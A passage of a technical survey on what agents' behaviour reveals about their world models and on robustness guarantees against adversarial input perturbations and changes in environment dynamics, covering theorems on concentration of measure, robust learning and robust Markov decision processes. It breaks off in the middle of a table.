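Short goals require much less knowledge. Richens and colleagues also study agents that are optimal for goals that must be met in the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. They prove that its policy implies no informative bound on the transition probabilities.

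Rare events are another exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001 and the agent's guarantee has δ = 0.01 and a depth of 101, the permitted error is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. If the event is a fall down the stairs, a good record on goals up to that depth does not show that the agent accounts for the risk.

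Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents trained from random experience in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so no worst-case guarantee below δ = 1 applied. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its mean error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. The theorem and the experiments show that an observer can extract a world model from the policy, but not that the agent uses one to plan.

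### Different task families require different knowledge

An agent needs more knowledge to be robust to changes in its environment than to reach many goals in a fixed one. Richens and Everitt showed that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, including which variables influence others.

Richens and colleagues explain the difference with a state of two variables, one of which influences the other. If the variables are smoke and a smoke alarm, an agent planning in an unchanged building only needs to know how often the two occur together and how its actions affect them. Once someone has disconnected the alarm, the agent also needs to know that a silent alarm doesn't clear the smoke. The transition probabilities of the unchanged building generally don't reveal which variable influences the other, so an agent can be optimal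 for every goal there and still lack this knowledge.

Both results assume a bound on worst-case regret and a deterministic policy. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens both assumptions. The agent may randomize its actions, and only its average regret over a set of bets has to be low. The bets are like those about the drawer. If one alternative succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, an agent that picks the worse one with probability w has a relative regret of 0.75w, so a regret of 0.03 means it bets wrongly 4 per cent of the time. Bets with nearly even odds reveal little, because a wrong choice adds almost no regret.

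Nayebi combines the agent's betting probabilities into an estimate of each transition probability. The estimate's mean error over all transitions is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n

where n is the number of attempts in each bet and δ̄ is the average regret. The constants t and c depend on how far from even the odds must be before a bet counts. If one alternative must have a probability of at least 0.75, t is about 1.73 and c about 0.67. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.01, the first two terms add up to about 0.032.

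The second term, 0.015 in this example, does not shrink as the number of attempts grows. Even on deeper goals, an agent can have an average regret of 1 per cent because it is badly wrong about a few transitions and right about the rest. Average performance therefore constrains how accurate the agent's knowledge is on average, but doesn't show whether the agent understands the particular transition on which a safe outcome depends.

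Even perfect performance on these bets reveals only a limited kind of causal knowledge. If choosing an action amounts to intervening in the environment, Nayebi's estimate covers questions about interventions, such as how likely the car is to stop if the agent brakes. It doesn't generally cover counterfactuals, such as whether a car that failed to stop would have stopped if the agent had steered instead. Suppose braking and steering each avoid a collision half the time. They might succeed in the same situations or in opposite ones, and the transition probabilities would be the same either way.

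When the agent sees only part of the state, different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations on every goal up to a given depth, so low regret no longer identifies the true dynamics. Nayebi proves that the agent's memory must still distinguish histories that lead to sufficiently different predictions on the tasks. Tasks that fall into separate blocks favour separate modules, and a mixture of regimes favours an internal variable that tracks the current regime. In each case, the agent has to represent only the differences that the tasks test.

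An argument about finite automata leads to a related conclusion without any bets. An automaton here is a machine with finitely many internal states that reads the history and the goal one symbol at a time and then outputs an action. The argument uses a sequence of environments, each of which contains the previous one and adds new starting states and goals. A policy's score in each environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all starting states and goals. The faster this score grows along the sequence, the more robust the policy is.

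A large enough lookup table with a default action can score well in any one environment. But it has finitely many entries, so it repeats the default action on nearly all later goals, and its score eventually grows no faster than if it always took that action. A policy whose score grows faster than that of every constant policy therefore cannot be a lookup table. It must choose each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs, and a finite automaton can do that only by passing through loops. Such a policy has to exploit some repeating pattern in its inputs, though this is much weaker than having a model of the environment.

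### Certifying one transition at a time

If an agent knows some parts of its environment well and others badly, a worst-case failure rate over all goals reflects only the part it knows worst. Lu and colleagues therefore assess each transition separately, using bets that depend only on that transition's probability p.

Their bets use exact counts. For each r from 0 to n − 1, the agent can either take action a first and then obtain exactly r successes in n attempts, or take another action b first and then obtain exactly r + 1. An optimal agent compares two neighbouring binomial probabilities. Exactly r successes are at least as likely as r + 1 when

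p ≤ (r + 1)/(n + 1).

As r increases, the agent switches from b to a at the first value that satisfies this inequality. If it switches at r = k, then p lies between k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1), and the estimate p̂ is the midpoint, (k + ½)/(n + 1).

An agent with failure rate δ may pick the less likely count when the two probabilities are close, which widens the interval. For δ below 0.5, Theorem 3.2 gives

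|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

With n = 100, δ = 0.01 and p = 0.5, the agent switches at k = 50, so the estimate is 50.5/101, which is exactly 0.5. The first term of the bound is 1/(2 × 101 × 0.98), or about 0.0051. The second is 0.01 × 0.25/0.98, or about 0.0026. The total is about 0.0076.

In this formula, n is the number of attempts, and a bet with 100 attempts has a depth of 201. At that depth, the main bound of Richens and colleagues is 0.050, so the new bound is six to seven times tighter.

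The advantage disappears on very long goals because the second term doesn't depend on n. With 10,000 attempts, the new bound is still 0.0026, while the approximation that Richens and colleagues derive for small failure rates gives about 0.0003. Neighbouring exact counts become almost equally likely as n grows, so with 10,000 attempts an agent can switch about 25 counts too early or too late and lose only 1 per cent on any bet. Lu and colleagues claim a tighter bound only for small failure rates and moderate n.

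The filter that selects which transitions to certify has a more serious weakness, because it needs the true value of p or a trusted estimate. It takes the agent's first action on each bet, calculates the interval those choices imply, and certifies the transition if p lies inside. Lu and colleagues suggest obtaining p from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements, and describe the result as a scoped audit in a trusted testbed. They emphasise that calculating p̂ from the agent's choices does not require p. But someone who already has p could compare it with p̂ directly, so the certificate would add little.

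The filter also never checks whether the agent carries out its bet. An agent that chose every first action correctly and then did nothing would pass, even though its probability of success on each goal was zero. An agent with failure rate δ must pass, but passing does not show that an agent has that failure rate. In the sense used for robustness certificates, the procedure certifies the accuracy of an implied estimate, not a lower bound on performance.

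According to a lemma in the same paper, if two models differ by at most Δ in total variation on every transition, the success probabilities they assign to a plan of m steps differ by at most mΔ. If every action has two possible outcomes and each estimate is accurate to within 0.0076, a ten-step plan with an estimated success probability of 0.95 has a true probability of at least 0.87. For a plan of 100 steps, the permitted difference is 0.76, so the bound is nearly useless. The calculation also assumes that the testbed has the same dynamics as the environment where the agent will work. Otherwise, the guarantee has to cover a set of possible dynamics.

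### Tests in a gridworld and a maze

Lu and colleagues first tested the filter in a gridworld with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents, each on 4,000 steps of random movement. The agents estimated the transition probabilities from this experience, assigned equal probability to all outcomes where they had no data, and planned with the resulting model.

Certified transitions had much lower errors than uncertified ones, and their errors fell as n increased. Part of this difference comes from the design, because the filter uses the true probability to remove transitions where the agent's choices imply a wrong value. The filter removed most transitions. At a failure rate of 0.01, it certified 26 per cent of those tested with n = 25, 7.3 per cent with n = 100 and 3.2 per cent with n = 400, but at a failure rate of 0.15 it certified 35 per cent with n = 400.

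For n = 100 and a failure rate of 0.01, Lu and colleagues contrast a new bound of 0.67 per cent with 5.31 per cent for the earlier method. According to their appendix, however, 5.31 per cent is the gap between the earlier bound and the observed mean error. The corresponding gap for the new bound is 0.35 per cent, so the mean error was about 0.32 per cent and the earlier bound about 5.6 per cent. The new bound is considerably tighter by either measure, the bound or the gap.

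The second test used a 625-cell maze where the agent had learned from 30,000 random steps. Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently reached the key and then the door. On the way to the pen and paper, it repeatedly walked into walls and got stuck in loops.

This suggests that certification can identify where an agent plans reliably. However, the agent chose its routes with an explicit model built from its own experience, so one would expect it to plan badly wherever it had little data. The number of times it had visited each cell might have predicted the same failures without access to the true probabilities, but Lu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

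A further experiment, in an environment based on Atari games, does not fit the theorem. At a failure rate of 0.01, the mean error on certified transitions rose from 0.028 with n = 10 to 0.053 with n = 100, where the theorem allows at most 0.0076. A mean can't exceed a bound that holds for every certified transition, so the filter, the estimates or the reported numbers must differ from what the theorem describes. Lu and colleagues say these results support their main qualitative claims, but they do not discuss the discrepancy.

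### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

A robot that keeps walking into a wall may have a map that wrongly shows a door there, or it may have a correct map and plan badly. An observer who assumes the robot is competent will conclude in both cases that its map is wrong.

Theorem 3.3 of Lu and colleagues addresses this kind of mistake. Suppose an agent's failure rate exceeds γ on every goal in some set. An observer looks for a model of the environment in which the same behaviour would have a failure rate of at most δ, where δ is smaller than γ. For at least one action in one state, that model's probabilities for the next state must differ from the true ones, in total variation, by more than

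(γ − δ)P* / ((2 − δ)n)

where P* is the best achievable probability of success on a goal in the set and n is the number of steps. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.01, P* = 0.9 and n = 10, the difference is at least 0.022.

Lu and colleagues also state that such a model always exists, but their proof assumes its existence instead of constructing it. The claim is false in general. If the goal is to press the green button now and the agent presses the red one, the agent fails under every possible model of the environment. The proof does establish that any model that makes a failing agent look competent must be wrong somewhere.

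They use Theorem 3.3 to argue that the 1/n term in their certification bound is the best possible, but the theorem concerns agents that fail, while the bound concerns agents that nearly always choose well. A simpler argument works for an optimal agent and these particular bets. Its choices can switch at only n + 1 points, counting the cases where it always makes the same choice. These points divide the values of p between 0 and 1 into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. The agent makes the same choices throughout that interval, so no estimate based on them can guarantee an error below 1/(2(n + 1)).

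## How large and how varied input perturbations can be

In the corridor, the guarantee failed once the adversary could change the sign's reading by half the distance between its two true values. A robot with a camera receives far more than one number, and the change needed to break the guarantee can be tiny compared with the whole input. Most theorems on this subject concern classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes. They also apply to a policy that chooses between a few actions based on its current observation, because such a policy in effect classifies each observation, for example as "brake" or "continue".

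### Why a small change can reach an error

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose, unrealistically, that these numbers are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The length of a typical input (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is then √150,528, or about 388.

Suppose also that the classifier is wrong whenever the first number exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1 per cent of inputs. The first number is positive in half of all inputs, so an adversary who can raise it by 2.33 can make the classifier wrong half the time. That change is 0.6 per cent of the length of a typical input. An adversary who can raise the first number by 4.65 can make the classifier wrong on 99 per cent of inputs.

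An error region of another shape might seem harder to reach, but this one is already the hardest. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, build on a classical result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If the classifier is wrong on a region with probability α, then the points within distance r of that region have a probability of at least

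Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + r)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A region on one side of a flat boundary attains this minimum.

In a spread-out distribution with many dimensions, most points lie near any set of non-negligible probability. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. The distance of 2.33 is the same for any number of dimensions, but for inputs of three numbers it exceeds the typical input's length of about 1.7.

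### Theorems for images and other distributions

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar result for images whose n numbers all lie between 0 and 1, so that each image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. They assume that the classifier labels every point, that it assigns at most half the cube to the class in question, and that the probability density of this class never exceeds some finite U. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

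1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

The other labels cover at least half the cube, so nearly all of its volume lies close to them. The remaining volume is small, so by the bound U its probability is also small.

For example, if two classes each fill half the cube evenly, then U = 2. The strength of the result depends heavily on how one measures a change.

| Limit on the change | Budget with 150,528 numbers | Share of the class misclassified or open to attack |
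|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 1, where the cube's diagonal is 388 | At least 99.94% |
| How many numbers change (ℓ0) | 1,000 | At least 99.5% |
| Largest change to any one number (ℓ∞) | 8/255, or eight steps of brightness | At least 6% |

The last figure is low because the class might depend on a single pixel, for example on whether it is brighter than ½. In that case, only images in which that pixel is within 8/255 of ½ are at risk.

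*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) covers a broader set of distributions, including Gaussians with correlated coordinates, the uniform distribution on a sphere, and the output of a smooth image generator fed with Gaussian noise. It assumes that the distribution satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality with a noise level σ. This implies that if a set has probability α, moving points a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2 ln(1/α)) can turn the whole distribution into its restriction to that set.

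The proof applies this to two sets, the errors and the points that are safe from changes of size ε. These sets are at least ε apart, so

ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/err)) + σ√(2 ln(1/safe))

where err and safe are their probabilities. If the classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of a class, the first term is 3.03σ. Once ε reaches 6.07σ, at most 1 per cent of the class can be safe.

Dohmatob's corollary for ℓ∞ changes is much stronger but false as stated. According to the corollary, the critical radius shrinks by a factor of √p for inputs of p numbers, but the proof converts between the two distances in the wrong direction. Suppose the input is 10,000 independent Gaussian numbers and a classifier is wrong only when the first exceeds 2.33. The corollary would limit its accuracy to 1 per cent if every number can change by 0.061. Its actual accuracy is 98.8 per cent, because the adversary still has to push the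 first number past 2.33. The radius does shrink this way when the errors depend on the sum of all the numbers. Changing each number by 0.023 is then enough to reach an error from half of all inputs.

These theorems also use different definitions of failure. Shafahi and colleagues count any small change that gives an image a label other than its original class, even if the changed image really belongs to another class. Prescott and colleagues count only labels that are wrong for the changed input, so a perfect classifier never fails. For an agent, the appropriate definition depends on what the adversary changes. Tampering with a camera leaves the correct action the same, but physically moving a barrier may change it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes results under both definitions in which the mean square change the adversary needs goes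 to zero as the dimension grows, provided that the data remain sufficiently spread out.

### Real data may be safer

The argument is weakest at that proviso. At ε = 10 and n = 150,528, the formula for the cube is informative only for values of U up to about 10²⁷⁴. If every number in a class of images used just 99 per cent of its range, U would be at least 10⁶⁵⁷. The distribution of real photographs is far more concentrated still, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the theorem gives no information about whether such photographs are vulnerable.

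Shafahi and colleagues use enlarged images of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set to show that high dimension alone does not cause vulnerability. Replacing every pixel with a block of four identical pixels quadruples the dimension but also doubles all Euclidean distances, so the best possible classifier is as robust as before relative to the size of the image.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a classifier can be robust only if the data are concentrated. If a classifier withstands Euclidean changes of size ε on all but a share δ of inputs from the n-dimensional unit ball, at least one class must have all but δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε). This is because a safe point lies at least ε inside the region with its label, and the inner part of a high-dimensional region has very little volume.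 For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball from 1 to 0.9 leaves only about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of its volume.

Two classes can concentrate on the same small set, so concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the sets where the other classes concentrate. Under both conditions, there is a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ.

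They give an example on the surface of a unit sphere. One class lies within distance 0.1 of a pole, with its points evenly distributed by distance from the pole, and the other class is spread over the rest. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates them. A change of 0.01 can move only the outer tenth of the first class across the cut, and almost none of the second class is that close, so the attack succeeds on about 5 per cent of inputs. With 150,528 dimensions, the same change would leave 99.97 per cent of a class spread evenly over the sphere vulnerable if the classifier assigned that class at most half the surface. The result is consistent with Shafahi and colleagues, who list extreme densities among the ways to escape their theorems. It proves that a robust classifier exists but gives no general method of finding one.

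Measurements on real images support the same conclusion. Prescott and colleagues searched for an error region of a given size that few images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, come near. For ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, they estimated that a classifier with errors only in that region could be robust on more than 93 per cent of images, compared with about 82 per cent in the best earlier estimate. They conclude that concentration is not the main reason why current classifiers fail on these images. This is fairly strong evidence against blaming the geometry of the data, although it does not show that such a classifier can be trained.

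Some later theorems apply to particular types of networks rather than to all classifiers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers image networks with random weights and cites earlier proofs for trained two-layer networks. Such results can explain why a given design fails without ruling out a better one.

### The data that robust learning requires

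Even if a robust classifier exists, a learner may be unable to find it from examples. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, study inputs of n bits and an adversary who can flip ρ of them. They call a class of rules robustly learnable if the number of examples needed grows no faster than some power of n.

If the inputs can follow any distribution, no non-trivial class of rules can be learned robustly, even against an adversary who can flip only one bit. Suppose the correct rule is to copy either the first or the second of two warning lamps, and both lamps always match in training. Either rule fits the examples perfectly. Once the adversary switches one lamp, the rules disagree, and the learner, like the robot in the corridor, can't tell from its training which one is correct.

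For less contrived distributions, such as independent random bits, whether robust learning is possible depends on ρ. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that rules requiring every bit in some list to be 1 are robustly learnable if ρ grows like log n, but not if it grows faster.

A rule with 40 bits on its list illustrates why. Only about one random input in 10¹² has all 40 bits set to 1, so the learner sees only negative examples, whichever bits are on the list. But in a typical input about half of those bits are already 1, and an adversary who can flip 20 bits can usually set the rest. The learner then has to label an input on which different possible rules disagree. If the list has ten bits and the adversary can flip five, about one example in a thousand is positive, which is manageable. By this reckoning, each additional flip allows two more bits on the list and so quadruples the data required.

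This limit applies to learning from random examples. A learner that can choose inputs and ask for their labels can identify the list with n questions by starting with all bits at 1 and switching them off one at a time.

An older theorem cited by Gourdeau and colleagues shows that an adversary who flips on the order of √n bits of an n-bit input can raise any classifier's error from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. For an input of 10,000 random bits, about 116 flips suffice. The theorem applies even to a classifier written by hand, provided it makes some errors.

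### The model size that a smooth fit requires

Many certificates rely on smoothness. If a classifier's score changes by at most L for each unit of distance, L is its Lipschitz constant, and a lead of m over the decision threshold protects the decision against changes smaller than m/L. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, show that a small model cannot both fit noisy labels closely and have a small Lipschitz constant. For n examples with d numbers each, a model with p parameters that fits the labels better than the noise level by a margin ε has, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

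L ≥ ε√(nd/p).

The proof is a counting argument. A fixed smooth function has nearly the same value on most inputs if the data are concentrated in the sense above. Its chance of matching the noise in n labels is therefore extremely small, at most of order exp(−ε²nd/(10⁴cL²)), where c describes the data distribution. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, again ignoring logarithms. We should expect one of them to match the noise only if p is at least of order ε²nd/L².

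CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so if constants are ignored, a smooth fit requires about 150 million parameters, far more than the 50,000 or so needed for a fit that doesn't have to be smooth. The proved bound is much weaker. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the original bound with a factor of 1/512. With ε = 0.1, c = 1 and the logarithms left out, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L exceeds 1 for CIFAR-10 only if the model has five parameters or fewer. The original theorem also requires about 3.3 million examples at that ε for 95 per cent confidence. The theorem is therefore a guide to how model size should scale, but it doesn't show that any particular network is too small.

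The law does not constrain a model that stops fitting at the noise level. A large Lipschitz constant may also come from one steep spot that the agent never visits. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption of concentrated data, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* covers data from a Markov chain, where each example depends on the previous one. Such data is closer to what an agent collects as it acts.

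### Protection against one change can expose another

A perturbation class may contain only small changes and still be too varied for any agent to withstand. Suppose a car has one strong sensor, which reads +1 if the road is clear and −1 if it is blocked, and 100 weak sensors, which read +0.1 or −0.1. One adversary can change every reading by up to 0.2, and another can replace any single reading. The car can withstand the first by trusting the strong sensor and the second by taking a majority vote of the weak ones. But it can't withstand both if it doesn't know which it faces, because when the strong sensor reads +1 and every weak sensor reads −0.1, either the road is clear and the first adversary changed the weak readings, or the road is blocked and the second replaced the strong one.

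No policy withstands both adversaries, because an input with the strong sensor at +1 and all the weak ones at −0.1 could come from a clear road altered by the first adversary or a blocked road altered by the second. This holds even if the car never faces both adversaries at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that such trade-offs must occur in a simple statistical model.

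But the conflict depends on the sizes of the perturbations. If the first adversary can only change each reading by less than 0.1, the weak sensors' readings keep their signs, and a majority vote withstands both adversaries, even when they act together.

Researchers have also trained networks against several kinds of perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares one such method with Tramèr and Boneh's models on CIFAR-10, where each input value could change by up to 4/255 or the absolute changes could add up to about 7.8. It notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from new random points, so the accuracy they report may be too high. The comparison uses accuracy under attack, which does not prove that a network is robust.

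A certificate in one norm also covers some changes measured in another, but often very few. Suppose a decision is certified against Euclidean changes of length up to 1 in an image of 150,528 numbers. The certificate also covers any change whose absolute values add up to at most 1 (the ℓ1 norm). But if every number may change, it covers changes of only up to 1/388 in each, which is less than one step of brightness.

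Two sound certificates for the same agent, one for each type of change, together cover an adversary who uses either type alone, but not one who uses both at once. A Euclidean change of 0.5 followed by a change of 8/255 to every number in the input can have a total length of 12.7, so a single Euclidean certificate would need at least that radius to cover it.

Pal and colleagues certify robustness without choosing a norm. They assume that each class lies near a low-dimensional flat subspace, and build a classifier whose certified regions are polyhedra shaped by the training examples. These polyhedra can extend far in directions that don't affect the class. On MNIST, their method and randomized smoothing, which is based on random noise, each certified some changes that the other could not. Combining the two covered more changes than either alone.

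### Learning without knowing the perturbation type

An agent's designer may know only a list of candidate perturbation types. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) ask when a learner can still do nearly as well under the true type as the best classifier in a given collection. They assume the collection has finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings it can produce.

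Learning is possible from examples alone if the candidate perturbation types are nested, like balls of increasing radius, and some classifier in the collection withstands the true type perfectly. The learner looks for the largest candidate that some classifier can withstand on all the training examples. This can fail if no classifier is perfect, because the learner can't tell from the examples how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

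With two nested families of perturbations, training examples are not enough to find a robust classifier, even when a perfect one exists. Suppose a classifier uses a threshold on a line to separate one class at −3 from another at +3. If the adversary can move the left class by four and the right class by one, the threshold must lie between 1 and 2. If the distances are reversed, it must lie between −2 and −1. The training data are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which threshold is right, and the wrong choice fails on half the inputs.

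A *perfect attack oracle* solves this problem for any finite number of nested families. Given a classifier and an input, the oracle either returns a successful attack or confirms that none exists. This is a strong requirement, because confirming robustness for a single input is what a complete certification procedure does. The oracle is still not enough for some infinite collections of candidates. For example, if the two classes on the line can together cross the whole gap of six, only one threshold works, and a finite number of queries may never identify it.

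The learner can also abstain. In the example with two families, it can learn one threshold for each and label an input only where the two thresholds agree. An attacked input may then fall between the thresholds and receive no label, which Lechner and colleagues do not count as an error. If the collection also has a finite disagreement coefficient, this approach works for every perturbation type that some classifier in the collection can withstand perfectly. For an agent, the value of abstaining depends on what it can do instead. A robot may be able to stop and wait for help, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight. An adversary who can force an agent to abstain can also still prevent it from finishing its task.

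The guarantees also require a lot of data. For nested candidates, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d·2ᵈ, where d is the VC dimension. This factor is about 10,000 for d = 10 and 21 million for d = 20, and the VC dimension of a large neural network is far above 20.

### Sizes and combinations that remain open

For observations like the Gaussian inputs above, the largest Euclidean change that could leave 95 per cent of inputs safe is 0.68 if the agent misjudges 1 per cent of unperturbed inputs, and 3.1 if it misjudges one in a million. A change of 10 would require an error rate of about one in 10³¹. Larger Euclidean radii are realistic only if the observations lie in small, well-separated parts of the space, which a designer has to establish for the data in question.

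Even if only 5 per cent of inputs are unsafe, the risk of encountering one grows over a long task, just as small losses per sub-goal compound. A worst-case guarantee therefore needs a margin at every observation where a wrong action would be unacceptable.

The same caution applies to the type of change. An agent can withstand fairly large changes to all its readings if a few strong readings determine the right action. It can withstand arbitrary changes to a few readings if many others provide the same information. A guarantee against both types is still possible if no permitted changes can make two situations look alike when their correct actions are incompatible. If the candidate sets of permitted changes are nested, certifying the agent against the largest set covers all the others, provided that the agent can still perform its task at that size.

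## Bounded changes in the environment's dynamics

An agent can observe everything correctly and still fail because its actions no longer have the effects it learned, as when ice doubles a car's braking distance. Guarantees against such changes assume a limit on how far the environment's dynamics may depart from a model.

### The worst model in a set

The standard model of a task in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces this single model with a set 𝒫 of models around a nominal one, usually the designer's best estimate. It judges a policy π by its expected discounted reward R(π, P) under the worst model P in the set. The best robust policy therefore achieves

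max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

This value is the threshold c in the guarantee, and 𝒫 is the perturbation class.

In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed how to solve the problem one state at a time, for sets that meet a condition explained below. Their robust Bellman equation is

v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)·[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

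where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value v(s) is the most that the agent can guarantee from state s. The set 𝒫(s, a) contains the permitted probability distributions over the next state after action a. For each next state, the bracket adds the immediate reward to the discounted value that the agent can guarantee from there. An imaginary adversary picks the distribution with the lowest average, and the agent picks the action for which this lowest average is highest. If each set contains only the nominal distribution, the formula becomes the ordinary Bellman equation.

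Suppose a robot can take a ramp or a corridor. The ramp leads to a goal worth 10 with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot falls and gets 0. The corridor always leads to a room worth 8.5. Under the nominal model, the ramp is better because it averages 9. If an adversary may move 0.1 of the ramp's probability from the goal to a fall, the ramp's worst-case average is 8, and the robot should take the corridor.

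To solve the equation, one starts with any guess for v and repeatedly inserts the current guess into the right-hand side to get the next one. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to reduce the error to 1 per cent of its initial size, and with γ = 0.99, 459 rounds are enough.

### Separate choices in each state

The equation requires the set of models to be *rectangular*, which means that the adversary's choice of transition probabilities in one state does not restrict its choices in the others. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the probabilities for all the actions in a state jointly. In an sa-rectangular set, which the equation above assumes, it also chooses separately for each action.

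The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explain why rectangularity helps. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces its own Markov decision process, in which its actions are the permitted transition probabilities and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Rectangularity lets the adversary choose independently in each state, as the agent can in an ordinary decision process. The standard methods for finding a best policy therefore also find the worst model.

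Without rectangularity, even computing the worst case of a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore find the worst case to within ε in time polynomial in the size of the problem and log(1/ε).

Grand-Clément's notes adapt a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues that uses a route-finding problem. A traveller moves at random between n towns along one-way roads, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the traveller is in the home town. The adversary sets the probability of each road to keep the traveller away from home. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1. The probabilities of the roads into each town must also add up to 1, and this constraint links the adversary's choices.

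Under this constraint, the average time between visits home is at most n steps. The adversary does best if every return takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if the roads allow a round trip through every town exactly once. With five towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case total reward is 1/(1 − 0.9⁵), or 2.44, if such a trip exists, and more if it doesn't. Computing the worst case therefore determines whether such a trip exists, which is an NP-hard problem. The agent has no decisions to make in this example, so the difficulty comes entirely from finding the worst model.

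Researchers have looked for less restrictive conditions, with limited success. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that rectangular sets are the only ones for which a state-by-state equation gives the worst case under all reward functions. Some other sets work if the reward does not depend on the next state, but each has a rectangular counterpart that gives every policy the same worst-case value, so it is no less pessimistic than that counterpart. Other methods may still work for particular sets. For example, the hardness construction uses many linear constraints, while *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets with a single limit on the total change.

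### The cost of separate choices

Suppose a robot has to lift a box and then release it. A tighter grip makes lifting more reliable and releasing less so. The two steps succeed with probabilities 0.9 + t and 0.9 − t, where t is unknown but lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The robot completes the task with probability

(0.9 + t)(0.9 − t) = 0.81 − t²

which is never below 0.80. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose a different t for each step, so it can lower both probabilities to 0.8. The guarantee then falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although no single grip is that bad.

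The gap widens over longer tasks. If the grip stays the same for five boxes in a row, the true worst-case probability of delivering them all is 0.33, but the rectangular calculation gives 0.11. The gap can also change the decision. If a conveyor belt delivers a box with probability 0.7, the belt looks better under the rectangular calculation, although the robot is always more reliable.

Letting the adversary choose separately for each action makes the guarantee even more pessimistic. Suppose exactly one of two buttons opens a door, and the agent doesn't know which. If the adversary makes one choice for both buttons, an agent that tosses a coin succeeds with probability ½. If it chooses separately, it can make both buttons useless, and the guarantee drops to 0. However, separate choices simplify the calculation, and some deterministic policy is always optimal.

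The robust Bellman equation also does not account for what an agent could learn about its environment. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons. The right button, which is always the same one, leads to a room with a reward of 1, and the other leads to an empty room. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tosses a coin every time guarantees an expected discounted reward of 2.37. An agent that tosses once and then uses what it has learned guarantees 4.29, but its choices depend on its history as well as its current state.

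This advantage disappears if the set also includes a model where each button works half the time, because the agent then has nothing to learn. Grand-Clément proves more generally that memory cannot improve the guarantee if an s-rectangular set is closed and contains every mixture of its models.

One benefit of this pessimism is that the guarantee can also cover a model that changes during the task. If the policy acts on the current state alone and the set is rectangular, an adversary that may change the model at every step can do no more harm than one that must keep it fixed. The 0.64 figure for the box-lifting robot therefore also holds if its grip loosens and tightens during the task.

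### Choosing the set from data

Designers usually estimate the transition probabilities from data and include every model within some distance of the estimate. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) covers three measures of distance. The total variation distance is defined here as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The chi-square distance is the sum of the squared changes, each divided by the nominal probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p log(p/p₀), where p is the new probability and p₀ the nominal one.

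The choice matters most for rare events. The table shows how high the adversary can raise the probability of a fall when the radius is 0.1 and the action ends either in a fall or in safety.

| Nominal probability of a fall | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
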